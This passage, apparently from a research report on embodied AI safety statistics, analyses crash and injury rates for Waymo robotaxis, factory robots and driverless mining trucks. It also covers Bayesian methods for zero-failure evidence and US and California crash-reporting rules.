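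Rates also differ between sites. In the data behind *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had about 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10 in Austin, though the mileage for each city is an estimate. An average over both cities would misstate the rate in each. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a Bayesian model that estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. That is the right target, but it leaves less data for each estimate. If an analyst sorts robot-hours into ten kinds of setting and shares no information between them, each kind needs its own three million injury-free hours to support an upper limit of one injury per million hours.

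Events may also cluster, because one bad update or one carelessly run site can cause several injuries. If 100 injuries came in 20 groups of five, each group with a single cause, they would carry roughly as much information as 20 independent injuries, and the margin of error would be 44% instead of 20%.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. A robot that clears the same table 1,000 times may in effect have passed only one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, confidence eventually starts to fall as the failure-free run grows longer. A few failures can even increase confidence if they are scattered through the record, because they are evidence that the tests were not all repeating each other.

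Finally, companies tend to begin where the work is easy. A robot might spend two years in warehouses with trained staff and then move into homes with toddlers. For a long time after the move, most of the hours in the company's safety statistics would come from warehouses, while most of the danger would be in homes.

Old evidence transfers poorly even when the new setting looks safer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. For a robot moved from warehouses to homes, the new setting looks more dangerous, so there is little reason to expect the warehouse evidence to count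 for even that much.

### What prior evidence can buy

People know something about a robot before they put it into service. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates that distribution as evidence arrives.

When no events have been recorded, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. Priors that supposedly express no information gave bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

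Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability should, after t hours without a failure, give even odds that it will last another t hours. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it beforehand. A system that met Butler and Finelli's far stricter requirement would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would need an average of 114 years to produce one. A limit of one robot injury per million hours is 10,000 times less demanding, so a good prior might make an otherwise impossible test feasible.

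An assessor could invent a prior that gives the answer they want. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and others have developed, is meant to prevent this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

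Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If no deaths have occurred, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on the goal itself and 10% just above the human death rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to expose. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means raising them to 19 to 1. For this case their theorem reduces to roughly:

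**miles needed = ln(19 × doubt ÷ confidence) ÷ (limit − goal)**

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles of driving instead of 275 million, while one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. However, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than that goal.

The same formula applies to robots. If the limit is one injury per million hours and the goal is one per 100 million, being 90% confident before the test that the robots meet the goal reduces the test from three million hours to about 750,000. The fleet of 1,000 would need four and a half months instead of 18.

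Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of the software. After 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, the assessor needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong prior applied only to the old version. In the robot example, 19 million miles corresponds to about 200,000 hours, which would take the whole fleet more than five weeks. A company that updates its robots every week would replace each version before observing it for long enough, even with 99% confidence in each update.

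*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) has a more modest goal, which is to calculate how much longer a fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds, say, 5%. If an assessor was initially 90% confident that the system had no safety-relevant faults, the fleet can extend its mishap-free record about fivefold before reaching that limit. A fleet growing at a steady rate would get there in about one and a half times the period it has already been running. A hundredfold extension requires about 95% initial confidence, so the record adds almost nothing.

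Such a prior is plausible for a machine with a narrow task in a closed area, such as a driverless truck in a mine. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for self-driving cars sold to the public, and a foundation-model robot in a home seems more similar to the car. For the home robot, the best hope for a strong prior is a simple, separate safeguard that engineers can check thoroughly, such as a device that stops the arm when anyone comes near. But the safeguard justifies confidence only about the hazards it covers, and a device that reliably prevents blows won't stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

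An upper bound isn't always the right number to use. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound made the illness look less likely because it is a higher false-positive rate than the best estimate. A regulator checking whether a robot meets a limit needs a bound, but an insurer setting a premium, or anyone comparing accidents with attacks, needs the average of the whole distribution.

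Engineering evidence is of little help in estimating p. Checking the robot's software can justify confidence in s, but it can't show how often the robot's owner will leave a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove. A prior for p has to come from observing kitchens, wards and warehouses, which could begin before the robots arrive.

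## How was a comparable rate obtained for self-driving cars?

Robotaxis are the best-measured kind of embodied AI. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, publishes how far its cars drive without a driver, how often they crash, and an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Its latest figures, released in September 2026, run through June and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the fleet's pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total had probably passed 320 million by the end of September.

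| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the highest human benchmark is more than three times the lowest. The cars look 90% safer than people in San Francisco and only 65% safer in Los Angeles mainly because the benchmarks differ. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how Waymo built the benchmarks.

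### Making the two rates comparable

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo lists the category it assigned to each report, so outsiders can repeat the count. No federal rule requires Waymo to publish its mileage, and without the mileage the reports would be misleading. For example, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that the company's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile had fallen.

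A "crash" also has to mean the same thing for both kinds of driver. Waymo reports even slight contact. In 41% of its reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers call the police about a bump like that, so Waymo bases its main comparison on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

The human rate should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match Waymo's. When a robotaxi and a private car collide, Waymo's record gains one crashed vehicle, and its mileage includes only its own car. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

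Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police files don't list untouched vehicles. This keeps the comparison fair but narrows what the rate covers. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the rate leaves that crash out.

The next adjustment raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the recorded rate is divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate with no published margin of error, and Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ from city to city. Airbag deployments provide a check because Waymo does not apply this correction to them. Waymo's cars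 had 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, against a benchmark of 1.61, which is also 82% lower.

The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average across the city is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving there should be compared with a human rate of 5.2 instead. Waymo does this calculation for small map cells, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo's cars drive there, and publishes the cell data.

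### Night driving, newer cars and empty seats

Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its benchmark to the hours its cars drive. If robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles late at night than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. The result also shouldn't be applied to snowy places or freeways, because none of the five areas gets much snow and the benchmark covers only surface streets.

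The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. That suits estimates of what happens when robotaxis replace average traffic, but it doesn't show how the software compares with a sober person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. It is harder to isolate how much sobriety contributes, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

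Empty robotaxis lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no passengers to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Waymo says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or outside, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbags deployed in Waymo's own vehicles 95% less often than in the benchmark, so empty seats can't be the main explanation for its low injury rate.

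Empty miles also affect the denominator. If half the miles in every city were empty, the rate would be about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still around a third of the benchmark. Waymo suggests that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall mileage by more than 80%. This understates its case, because at the published rates robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

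### Three serious crashes

Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, which gives a margin of error of around 14%. They imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The 95% interval for the rate of these serious crashes runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a factor of 14, using the Poisson arithmetic of the previous section. Even the top of the interval is 85% below the human benchmark. The data therefore strongly support the claim that these crashes are rarer than with human drivers, but give only a very rough estimate of how rare. Reducing the margin of error to 20% would require 96 such crashes, which would take about 43 years at the present rate and mileage.

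With so few events, the counting rules matter. Waymo requests the police report only if its own federal report lists the injury as serious or fatal, and then counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If no police report arrives in time, Waymo marks the case "unknown". Waymo would apparently not count a crash that it reported as moderate and the police coded as incapacitating, while the same crash between two human drivers would count. Three missed cases would double Waymo's rate but would not change the comparison much, because human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance.

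Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for them because its fleet has driven too few miles. The fleet has covered almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take to show that self-driving cars match the national death rate, but their calculation assumes that nobody dies during those miles.

The totals also pool every version of the software since driverless service began. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo can expect about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate the quarterly rate to within about a third. An update that doubled injury crashes would show up within a quarter, but one that raised them by 20% could go unnoticed for years. Waymo can expect only about one serious crash every two quarters, which is too few to judge a single version.

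### The Standing General Order

The reports behind Waymo's crash count exist because of an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes its scope. It applies to named manufacturers and operators, now 106 of them, and to two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. A crash on a public road is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome meets one of these conditions:

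| Outcome | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Yes | No | 5 days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |

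These conditions date from June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that companies previously had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and collisions with vulnerable road users. They also had to report every crash of an automated car, however slight, and Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow. The 2025 changes removed most duplicate reports and the monthly form that companies filed even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA argued that one-day reporting forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends, although its own follow-up often began several days later.

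*Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (AAMVA, 2026), written for the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, objects to the new damage threshold. Under that threshold, nobody has to report a crash that causes only slight damage, even if another car hit a robotaxi that should have detected it and moved away. AAMVA argues that patterns in such small failures can be the first sign of a systematic defect.

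The threshold may also affect Waymo's injury rate. Waymo states that the order covers every crash with an alleged injury. But under the conditions in the table, a low-speed bump from behind doesn't seem to be reportable if it causes $500 of damage and a passenger gets a sore neck but doesn't go to the hospital. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. The effect is probably small, because Waymo may report such cases anyway and repairs to a car covered in sensors rarely cost less than $1,000.

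Federal approval for collecting the reports lasts three years and was last granted in March 2023. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA asked for three more years and left the order's requirements unchanged. It declined to require total mileage, describing the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a basis for comparing companies. It can request a company's mileage during an investigation if needed. It also refused to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies.

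NHTSA plans to turn its crash reporting order into a permanent regulation. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the agency had intended to propose the regulation in November 2025. Until a rule changes this, the federal government collects crash counts but relies on companies to volunteer the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

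A manufacturer has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. This hardly matters for Waymo, which runs its own cars and has sensors on them that register the slightest contact, but it matters a great deal for privately owned cars. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests consumer products, describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal crash investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that programme to send crash data.

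Consumer Reports wants any company that has the technology to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. That doesn't solve the problem, because a manufacturer that collects no crash data still has to wait for someone to tell it about a crash.

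Ford missed two deaths for weeks, so manufacturers have presumably never heard of many milder crashes. The reporting fraction for driver-assistance systems is therefore unknown, and it differs between companies. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. If two companies each had 100 reportable crashes, but one heard of 90 and the other heard of 30, the first would look three times as dangerous.

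Consumer Reports also complains that a company can ask NHTSA to withhold, as confidential business information, the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The written account is often the only part that explains how a crash happened. Without it, researchers can count crashes but can't tell whether a car malfunctioned or was working but misread its surroundings.

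### What other operators disclose

David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on its site, praises the company for publishing both crash details and mileage and hopes others will do the same. Tesla, by contrast, has for years reported the average distance its customers' cars travel between crashes while its driver-assistance software is on. A person supervises those cars, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. In the terms used here, the driver's interventions are part of s. Drivers also use such software disproportionately on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla had the written accounts of crashes involving its own robotaxis in Austin withheld from the federal files during 2025.

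Miles per crash is also an awkward unit because equal gains in miles don't reduce the crash rate equally. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

Fuller disclosure would not yet produce many precise rates. Companies testing self-driving cars in California logged a total of just over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At Waymo's injury rate, that distance would produce about six injury crashes across dozens of companies.

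### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California long required companies testing self-driving cars to report a different statistic, disengagements. A disengagement meant that the technology failed and switched off, or that safety required the test driver to take over. Companies testing with a driver had to report their mileage and each disengagement every year, and from 2018 those testing without one had to do the same. For companies with few crashes, disengagements seemed to be a more frequent event by which to judge safety.

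California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports. The department has a point, because the number of disengagements depends heavily on what a company tells its test drivers. If one company asks them to take over at the first doubt and another asks them to wait, the more careful company reports more disengagements even if the cars are identical.

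Companies now report four other things, besides crashes:

- **System failures.** A malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
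- **Miles travelled.**

The clearest gain is in mileage, because California now receives reports of crashes and distance driven from every permit holder, including commercial services. Reports of immobilizations fill another gap. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had been learning of such stoppages only from social media and the news. The power cut is a good example of a change in surroundings affecting working machines on ordinary trips.

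The replacement for disengagements may leave out some dangerous events, though. Suppose a test car is working normally but hasn't understood that a cyclist is about to turn, and the test driver grabs the wheel. Under the old definition, this was a disengagement because safety required it. Under the new one, it may not be reportable because nothing malfunctioned, although the definition includes "degraded" performance, which a company could read broadly. Such a takeover is a dangerous-context event that a person caught. The old reports included these events, but mixed them with a lot of noise.

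Hard-braking reports could recover some of them, if braking is a valid stand-in for danger. But the speed limit condition excludes a car that brakes for a child on a 25 mph residential street. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) also list braking reports only for test fleets, with monthly reporting from 26 August. Commercial fleets report crashes, immobilizations, system failures and mileage.

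### Dangers the cars handled

Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is the product of the steps in the harm-rate formula, and the rate alone isn't enough to work out the separate factors. It would be about the same if the cars met a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles and about one in 1,500 ended in an injury crash, or if they met one every 100,000 miles and about one in 15 did.

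The two cases lead to very different predictions for a new city. If its streets produced an extra 100 dangerous situations per million miles, Waymo's injury rate would rise by about 0.07 per million miles in the first case, which would be hard to detect. In the second case, it would rise by 6.7, to about twice the present human benchmark.

Waymo's cars record enough to help distinguish the two. Waymo says that at its scale, pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights "happen regularly", but it doesn't publish how many of these encounters occur or how they end. California's braking reports are the closest thing to a public count, but they omit the commercial fleet that drives most of the miles.

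## What do injury records for industrial, mining and surgical robots show?

Factories, mines and hospitals were using robots long before robotaxis carried passengers, and some of their injury records go back to the 1990s. These records mostly lack a measure of how much the robots were used, comparable to Waymo's mileage. The main studies of factory injuries have no robot-hours from which to calculate a rate. Data from two mining companies give rates per truck-hour, and there is a rough count of operations for surgical robots.

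### Four counts of factory injuries

American injury databases have no standard code for robots, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, so researchers search the written descriptions of injuries for words that suggest a robot was involved. The largest such study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* by Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), searched the files of Ohio's state-run insurer for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read the description in each claim and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

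Word searches can be much less accurate than that. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes a search of 91,957 American mining incidents that found 76 involving "automation". None of them involved automated mining equipment, and one involved a welder whose automatic visor a colleague had readjusted. Reviewers can remove false hits like these, but they can't recover an injury that somebody blamed on "the machine" without using any search term.

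Three other studies cover factory robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe-injury reports that employers must send to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) describes the rules for these reports and what they cover. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses a national census of workplace deaths. For Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses cases from government statistics and accident investigations.

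| Record | What triggers an entry | Coverage | Robot events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | A claim for medical care or lost wages | About two-thirds of Ohio's workers | 1,076 claims | 54 |
| US severe-injury reports, 2015–2022 | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | About half of US workers | 77 accidents | 10 |
| US census of workplace deaths, 1992–2017 | A death from an injury at work | All US states | 41 deaths | 1.6 |
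| Korean accident records, 2009–2019 | An operator's injury in official statistics or investigation files | Korea | 369 accidents | 34 |

The Korean total is the least certain. Lee and colleagues give a range of 27 to 49 accidents a year, but they place the lowest year in 2007, before their period begins. They also cite an earlier investigation of 273 robot accidents between 2011 and 2015, or about 55 a year. That is more than their own maximum, so either the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong. They remark that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but this compares raw counts, which mean little without the number of robots in each country.

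### Fifty-four claims in Ohio, ten accidents nationwide

Ohio's insurer recorded 54 robot claims a year, while the federal system, which covers far more workers, received about ten reports a year. Most of the difference comes from the reporting threshold. Of Ohio's 1,076 claims, 917 involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. The other 159 involved at least eight days off work. That is about eight a year, slightly fewer than the federal figure.

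The totals shouldn't match, though, because the two systems cover such different populations. Ohio had six of the 41 deaths that Layne counted, or 15%. If the state's share of robot injuries is similar, its insurer covers about 10% of the national total, and the federal reports cover about 50%. Eight serious claims a year in Ohio would then correspond to about 40 in the area of the federal reports, four times as many as employers reported. (Six deaths are a weak basis for a state's share, so the figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 100.)

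The threshold may also explain the remaining fourfold gap. A worker can miss two weeks with a strained back without being hospitalized or losing a finger. Fewer than five Ohio claims in 20 years included an amputation, whereas finger amputations are among the main injuries from stationary robots in the federal reports. If only two of Ohio's eight serious claims a year met the federal threshold, the two records would agree. Ohio's average also includes earlier years, when serious claims were more common. But nobody has published how many Ohio claims would have met the federal threshold, so employers' failure to report injuries could still explain some of the gap.

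Ohio's claims data leave out most very large employers because they insure themselves, so the car plants with the most robots may be largely missing. Only one of the Ohio claims was for a death, while Layne's study counted six deaths in Ohio over a partly different period. Of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, 29 happened at workplaces with more than 100 employees.

The costs are even more uneven than the injuries. Ohio's 1,076 claims cost $8.3 million, and six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of that. The average medical-only claim cost $816. An insurer that looked at two or three typical years might see none of the cases that determine a fair premium.

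### Why a 51% fall in claims is not a fall in the rate

Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but the number of claims depends on the number of robots and the reporting fraction as well as on the danger. Claims per robot fell by about 75% if the number of robots at insured workplaces doubled over the period, but hardly changed if that number halved because large employers switched to insuring themselves.

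Growth is the more plausible of these, because annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The rate per robot has probably fallen by more than half. But nobody has published the figure for Ohio's insured workplaces, and Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate claims per worker because some employers had no reliable headcount. The final year, 2020, was also unusual because the pandemic closed many factories for part of it.

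Changes in reporting alone could produce a decline in recorded injuries. Suresh and colleagues list several reasons injured workers don't file claims, including fear of retaliation and not understanding the compensation system.

The only increase in the data was in services sector claims, which rose from six in 2001 to eight in 2020. The rise is not statistically significant. Suresh and colleagues think it may reflect new kinds of service robot, but 98 of the sector's 158 claims came from agency workers in manufacturing, whose injuries count as services claims because a staffing agency employed them.

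### People inside the fence

Some robot-related claims involve no action by a robot. A fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In at least 19% of the claims, the robot had no power. The claims closest to an unintentional hazardous event are the 445, about 22 a year, in which an object or machine struck, caught or squeezed a worker. In some of these, the object was probably a workpiece rather than the robot.

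The deaths involve robots much more directly. In 32 of Layne's 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person who died, and 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The share during maintenance appears to have risen from 42% before 2005 to 73% afterwards, but part of that rise may be due to the case descriptions becoming longer and more detailed.

In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 46% while the robot was in operation. Even the accidents during operation typically involved something non-routine, such as an operator reaching in to remove a foreign object without stopping the robot. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour. This label describes what the operator did, so the robot may have been working normally with no way to detect a person. Many of these accidents therefore look like dangerous-context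 events, in which somebody was inside the fence while the robot ran its usual program.

Schoonover and colleagues describe a 2015 accident at a water-bottling company in Washington State. A driverless forklift detected an obstacle, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe that a worker knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic and did not press the emergency stop. Once the obstacle was gone, the forklift restarted automatically, as its makers had intended, and the forks came down and crushed him. The sensor that had stopped the forklift could not detect a person where he was kneeling.

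A foundation-model robot in a kitchen could hurt someone in the same way, by restarting while its owner is freeing a stuck drawer. But factory accident rates are a poor guide to the rates in homes, where people are within the robot's reach during ordinary work. In a factory, a fence keeps p low because people are seldom within reach when the arm moves, and most of the remaining danger arises during repairs and jams.

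Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but many of these probably involved conventional robots whose operators loaded parts or worked nearby, rather than robots designed to work beside people. Their category includes tasks such as welding and material handling, and the data begin in 2001, whereas they date the safety standards for collaborative robots to 2012 and 2016.

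### Driverless trucks in Australia

Driverless haul trucks are a closer comparison than fenced robots because they share roads with crewed vehicles and sometimes with people on foot. About 1,070 were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick.

Western Australia's regulator publishes short accounts of incidents that mines report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving automated equipment between January 2010 and May 2021, 53 of which involved haul trucks. The regulator also issues monthly digests, such as WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025), and injury rates for the mining industry. The rate for the first quarter of 2025 was 5.8 injuries per million hours worked (WorkSafe WA, 2026). This counts only hours that people worked, so a driverless truck that runs for 20 hours a day adds nothing to the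 denominator.

The New South Wales Resources Regulator's weekly summaries also include incidents from elsewhere. Its *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) describes a driverless truck that a controller in Western Australia had directed to turn right at an intersection. The wording matches WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, about an August 2014 collision with a crewed water cart. Counting incidents by publication date would add this crash, more than ten years old, to the 2025 total.

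These publications describe individual incidents but don't include the hours the driverless trucks ran or the tonnes they hauled, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an incident rate.

The descriptions are more useful for showing what goes wrong. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, reviewed the 53 truck incidents. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered the path that the control system had reserved for a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, the truck lost its grip on a wet road. These two types of incident, which don't require a broken part, make up more than half of the total. Haight and Burgess-Limerick attribute ten incidents to assorted mechanical or electrical failures.

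In July 2017, for example, an empty truck was descending a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It braked, left its lane and slid into an earth bank. Staff had apparently put too much water on the ramp, and an analysis of the truck's data showed it had operated as designed. A driver would probably have seen the wet surface and slowed down, but the truck relied on people to set a lower speed limit for that stretch of road.

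WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) describes a near miss involving two driverless trucks. A wireless network failure cut the trucks' communications and they stopped, as they should, so two operators went to move them manually. Virtual safety zones around nearby light vehicles were also keeping the trucks still. When staff deactivated the light vehicles' systems, the zones disappeared and both trucks, which could not detect a person on the ladder, drove forward as the operators were trying to board.

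In the best-documented case from New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in May 2019 and hit it repeatedly for about 14 seconds as it continued toward its programmed coordinates. The excavator's driver was unhurt. The bulldozer's remote operator, a trainee supervising three bulldozers, was dealing with a fault on another one, and no collision-avoidance system was operating.

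### What the mining companies' rates measure

Rio Tinto has released figures with a suitable denominator. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that its driverless sites had about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck-hours, compared with 2.76 at its crewed sites. They warn that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so the tenfold difference may partly reflect differences between the company's Australian mines and its others.

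A comparison within one mine avoids that problem. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia as it changed from crewed to driverless trucks. The crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and the driverless trucks had 866, only 11% fewer. Both rates are hundreds or thousands of times higher than Rio Tinto's because these incidents range from sore backs to damaged trays.

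Haight and Burgess-Limerick emphasise a much larger change at the same mine, where the overall rate fell by more than 90% in four years, from 590 to 51. The figures can't all be right. If crewed trucks averaged 968 and driverless trucks 866, the mine's average must lie between those values, yet its highest rate in any single year was 858. Almost all of the improvement came in the final year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. Such a sudden drop might mean that the data for that year were incomplete or that the mine had changed how it kept records.

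The 11% difference also needs adjusting for injuries to drivers, which can't happen in an empty cab. These made up 136 of the 566 incidents with crewed trucks, and many were to the back, shoulder or neck. Without them, the crewed trucks' rate would be about 735 incidents per million hours, lower than the rate for driverless trucks. Preventing those injuries is a benefit, but the data don't show that driverless trucks had fewer incidents of other kinds. Crewed trucks could also look safer than they were, because a driver may not report a small slide, while a driverless truck records every departure from its lane.

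The researchers first searched the company's database for health and safety events and nearly missed a significant share of the driverless incidents, which staff had filed under financial impact. When nobody is in the cab, a slide off the road can look like just a repair cost, even though it would have been a serious safety event if a light vehicle had been in the way. A household robot dropping a pan in an empty kitchen could easily be left out of a safety record for the same reason.

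Haul trucks provide this section's most relevant evidence about robots that misread their surroundings, but their rates apply only to mines. Workers there are trained and need permission to enter, and most vehicles broadcast their position to the trucks. None of this is true of a toddler in a kitchen with a robot. A control system also assigns each truck a route, so the trucks don't have to interpret open-ended requests. A foundation-model robot may face a higher p and a lower s than a haul truck, but the mining data can't show how large the differences are.

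### Surgical robots: a rate per operation

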